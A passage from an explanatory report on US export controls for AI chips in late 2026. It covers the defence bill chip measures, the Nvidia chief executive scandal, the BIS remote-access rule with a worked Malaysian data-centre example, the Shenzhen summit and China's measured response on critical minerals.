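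The Senate committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December. He said he would attend.

### The defence bill in early December

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century. Members often attach measures that might not pass on their own, because a president who dislikes one provision has to accept it or veto the whole bill.

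The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defense authorization bill by 15 October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The chip measures were in the manager's amendment proposed for the Senate version. As of mid-November, according to Mollenkamp, that amendment included a way to verify whether chips had been diverted and a ban on exporting certain very powerful chips.

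Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, gave the last approval. On 3 December, shortly before questioning Huang, he agreed to include the three bills. It was the first time he had signalled support for them, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Trump could still object, and Bessent had said in November that Nvidia's exports needed no further restrictions. But Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have to bargain. Delay would not help him much. Although unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, Democrats will then take control, and their leaders have been demanding these restrictions since September.

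On 4 December, congressional leaders expected to release the final defence bill within days. Both chambers still had to vote on it, and the chip provisions could change before then.

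## What happened when the US tightened the rules in November, and how might China retaliate?

On 16 November 2026, less than eight weeks after Xi left Washington, the Trump administration moved to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of advanced American chips in other countries. Several China specialists had warned that new chip restrictions could restart the fight over minerals. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Beijing does not appear to have taken any by early December. Instead, it extended a pause on its own mineral restrictions.

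### What analysts had warned

Paul Triolo believed the Busan truce traded American restraint on chips for Chinese restraint on minerals. If so, a large American tightening would give China a reason to use minerals as leverage again. Brookings had also warned of another round of escalation, and Trivium China thought Beijing would tolerate the controls only as long as Washington did not suddenly tighten them.

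In the forecast made closest to Xi's visit, Ryan Hass expected Xi to ask Washington to keep holding back on technology restrictions. He also thought both governments had good reason to avoid a fight, so his analysis pointed to caution as well as retaliation.

China had retaliated quickly before. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to the Biden administration's widening of chip controls, The Straits Times reported. In 2025 it announced its worldwide rare-earth controls ten days after the American affiliates rule took effect.

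### Why the rule came out in November

The Commerce Department had been working on a remote access rule for some time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, which cited two people familiar with the process, said the rule could help the department answer its critics. Those critics had become much louder because of the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

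The New York Times reported in late October that Huang had had an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, according to Tangermann (2026), in *“Diva Down:” Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*. On 11 November the newspaper reported a second affair, with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. Huang resigned the next morning. Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and appointed its first chairman, Harvey Jones. The company's shares fell 10% before the market opened, according to the Associated Press report *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), which added that the agency could not independently confirm the newspaper's reports.

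The affair became a matter of chip policy because the first woman had worked for Megaspeed, the Singapore company already under investigation over possible chip diversion. On 12 November, in its first statement since the scandal broke, Megaspeed said it took its obligations under US export law "extremely seriously". The Information separately linked Huang's ties to the executive, Alice Huang, to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. That figure could include chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia that served Chinese customers, and those sales would not necessarily have been illegal.

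Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the new rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing but less of its contents, since a rule this technical takes longer than two weeks to write. The Republican defeat in the midterm elections had also strengthened officials and lawmakers who wanted tighter controls.

Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) interpreted the rule as the Commerce Department's attempt to show that it was cracking down, after reports that it had ignored smuggling. But Commerce had not written the rule, and the Treasury and the National Security Council seem to have taken over an issue that Commerce had been slow to handle. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick still travelled to China with Trump, which Reuters took as a sign that he had kept the president's support.

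Huang was back as chief executive by 25 November, so Nvidia again had a leader who wanted to sell advanced chips to China.

### What the rule changed

Until November, BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It took that position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

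The new rule narrows that freedom by controlling the chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. As with direct sales, a Chinese developer cannot escape the rule by using a foreign subsidiary.

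"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, the measure BIS also uses for individual chips. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the chips available to such customers at one data centre or across several linked ones. Data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them so that they operate as a single system.

BIS will review these licence applications case by case, so the rule is, at least formally, less strict than the controls on direct sales. An application to sell Blackwell chips to a company in China faces a presumption of denial, but an application to let the same company use them in Malaysia does not.

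Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS considers these five countries especially likely to be used for diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

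BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from their countries, require licences for more chip sales or give them a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia therefore has a reason to police its data centres itself.

The rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to have foreign factories make the AI chips they design. Factories have to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and they now have fewer ways to show this for chips from some designers. This could matter to Huawei, since TSMC reportedly made many of the processors in Huawei's Ascend 910C.

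Finally, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced. That removed the worldwide licence requirement and a control on AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. For most countries, the November rule therefore loosened the law but changed nothing in practice.

The new restrictions took effect on 19 November under an interim final rule. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

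### A Malaysian data centre

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 1,000 Nvidia B200s for a data centre in Johor and plans to rent 400 of them to a Chinese AI developer. A B200 has a total processing performance of 36,000, so the developer would have access to:

400 × 36,000 = 14.4 million

That is above the threshold of 12 million. The developer could rent at most 333 B200s, or 757 of the older H200s, without crossing it.

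The seller has needed a licence since 19 November for two reasons. Malaysia is one of the five listed countries, so all 1,000 chips require a licence. The planned rental also triggers the separate control on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

Small changes to the example produce different results:

| Version of the case | Licence needed because of the country? | Licence needed because of the customer? |
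|---|---|---|
| The developer rents 400 B200s | Yes | Yes, at 14.4 million |
| It rents only 300 | Yes | No, at 10.8 million |
| It rents 200 at each of two linked sites | Yes | Yes, at 14.4 million in total |
| It rents 200 at each of two separate sites | Yes | Probably not, at 7.2 million each |
| The data centre belongs to an American company | No, if the exporter reports the sale | Yes |
| The data centre is in Japan | No | Yes |
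| The Chinese customer only runs shopping recommendations | Yes | No |

The last row reflects an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS does not think they pose the same security threat. But the chips used to select videos for a social media app can also train a language model, so a data centre would need to know what its customer was using them for.

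The rule also applies if the customer changes later. If the Malaysian company bought its chips to serve a local bank and decided a year later to rent 400 of them to the Chinese developer, it would need a licence, even though the chips had not moved.

If the rental had begun before the rule came out, the company would have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS warned that data centres that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Because data centres need new chips every few years, losing access to Nvidia could be worse for them than losing one customer. Morrison Foerster noted that BIS had made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier such arrangements, so some operators may have to worry about past rentals too.

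### How much the rule could hurt Chinese AI companies

The low threshold affects training much more than ordinary use. At the speed Ryan Cunningham estimated for Nvidia's GB300s, 333 of them would take about two years to complete the main training run of a model the size of Kimi K3. A company could rent smaller groups of chips at many data centres, but it would have to connect the sites to train a model, and they would then probably count as linked.

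The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The November rule threatens China's access to the rented data centres.

These figures depend on BIS being able to enforce the rule. The seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the Chinese customer, though under US export law that includes being aware of a high probability that there is one. BIS also requires sellers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. A chain of leases through several companies could still hide the final user, as Lutnick acknowledged in September. BIS could also approve many of the licence applications.

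### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November. Xi met him at the airport, breaking with nearly five decades of practice, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). They held talks the following afternoon, the day the chip rule took effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose agencies had helped draft the rule, sat beside Trump.

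According to the Chinese readout, the two governments would draw up an action plan for a stable relationship and cooperate more on AI and drug control. Xi said disagreements they could not resolve immediately "should be managed constructively". The talks ran into an unplanned lunch, which delayed a meeting with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) lists more results, including basic safety limits for AI, larger Chinese purchases of farm goods and about $60 billion in tariff reductions. The $60 billion is probably the total value of the goods covered by September's unfinished tariff plan, not a new deal. The leaders also agreed to maintain the truce but did not extend it beyond 10 January.

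It is unclear whether they discussed chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Trump said they had talked about "super intelligence", and Xi could have been alluding to the new rule when he mentioned disagreements. Xi may have left the complaint to his commerce ministry, which said that week that the restrictions violated the two leaders' understandings.

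Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, thought the warm welcome had a practical purpose. She said officials in Beijing blamed divisions within the Trump administration for the latest restrictions and saw Trump as their best hope of preventing more. In her view, China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" by negotiating with the friendlier members of his team before the G20 summit in Miami in December.

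### How China could retaliate

Rare earths are China's strongest option. It could bring back the controls it suspended after Busan, which would openly break the truce, or take longer to approve licences for the metals that already require them. Delays would be easier to deny and could still stop factories that have only a few weeks' supply of magnets. But each disruption gives American companies and their government another reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere.

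China could also apply narrower pressure through gallium, germanium and antimony. Gallium is used in radar and power electronics, germanium in infrared lenses and fibre-optic cable, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times, so American buyers would struggle to replace it quickly. They might obtain some through third countries, a weakness that a ban on sales to one country shares with American chip controls. When the rule came out, China's pause on its mineral ban was due to end on 27 November. Beijing could have retaliated by letting the pause lapse, without announcing anything new.

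China could also investigate American companies. It had promised in Busan to end its investigations of US chip companies, so opening new ones would be a clear but limited response. An investigation can hurt a company's sales before it concludes, because customers hesitate to buy products that may soon face a ban, as Nvidia's H20 did in 2025. But Nvidia would be an odd target now that Huang is back in charge.

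A formal ban on buying Nvidia's AI chips would achieve little because Beijing already rejects most of them. Even a ban on Nvidia's less advanced products would cost the company only about 2% of its revenue. Cancelling orders for soybeans or Boeing aircraft would hurt more people in the US, but it would have put the most pressure on Trump before the midterms. It would also break purchase commitments that help sustain the truce.

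### What China did

China first responded in the week of the Shenzhen summit, when its commerce ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures if Washington went ahead with the rule. The rule took effect despite the warning.

On 24 November, three days before the pause on its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire, the ministry extended it. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave the new end date as 27 January 2027. The Straits Times said the extension brought these minerals into line with the rest of the truce, which ends on 10 January, but Xinhua is the better source for the date. Shortly after the announcement, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing 737-8s. It was Boeing's largest order from a Chinese airline since 2017 and a quarter of the number China had promised in May to buy.

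Eight days after BIS released the remote-access rule, China chose to keep a mineral ban on hold. It had responded very differently to the affiliates rule a year earlier.

Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, suspected that the ministry had announced the extension early to send Trump a message. He called Huang's return "a huge victory" for China because it showed that Trump still believed in selling technology there. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thought Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce rather than rewarding Trump for Huang's return. There is no evidence that Huang's return prompted the extension or the Boeing order, and China had probably planned the extension beforehand.

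A simpler explanation is that Beijing did not yet know how much harm the rule would do. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China's response would depend on the effect on its companies and that it was showing "some patience" while American agencies worked out what they wanted. On 20 November, Bessent gave Beijing some reason to wait when he said that Nvidia's exports needed no further restrictions. Xi also had reasons to keep relations calm before the 2027 party congress.

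The warnings were wrong about open retaliation in November, but China could have slowed its rare-earth licences without announcing it, and the effect would appear only later in trade figures. American officials were already complaining about slow deliveries before the rule, so a deliberate slowdown would be hard to distinguish from the existing delays.

The analysts may still prove right about a further tightening. Zhao said Beijing kept a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move on chips went further. The bills that congressional leaders want to add to the defence bill could be such a move, particularly the MATCH Act, because China still needs foreign chipmaking machines. A US investigation into Chinese manufacturing overcapacity could also lead to new tariffs, but people familiar with the plans told The Straits Times that total tariffs would not exceed the rates already agreed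 with China. Greer expected the investigation to finish by the end of the year.

Beijing will have to decide on the truce before it knows how the November rule works in practice. The truce expires on 10 January, more than five weeks before existing data centres must have their licences.
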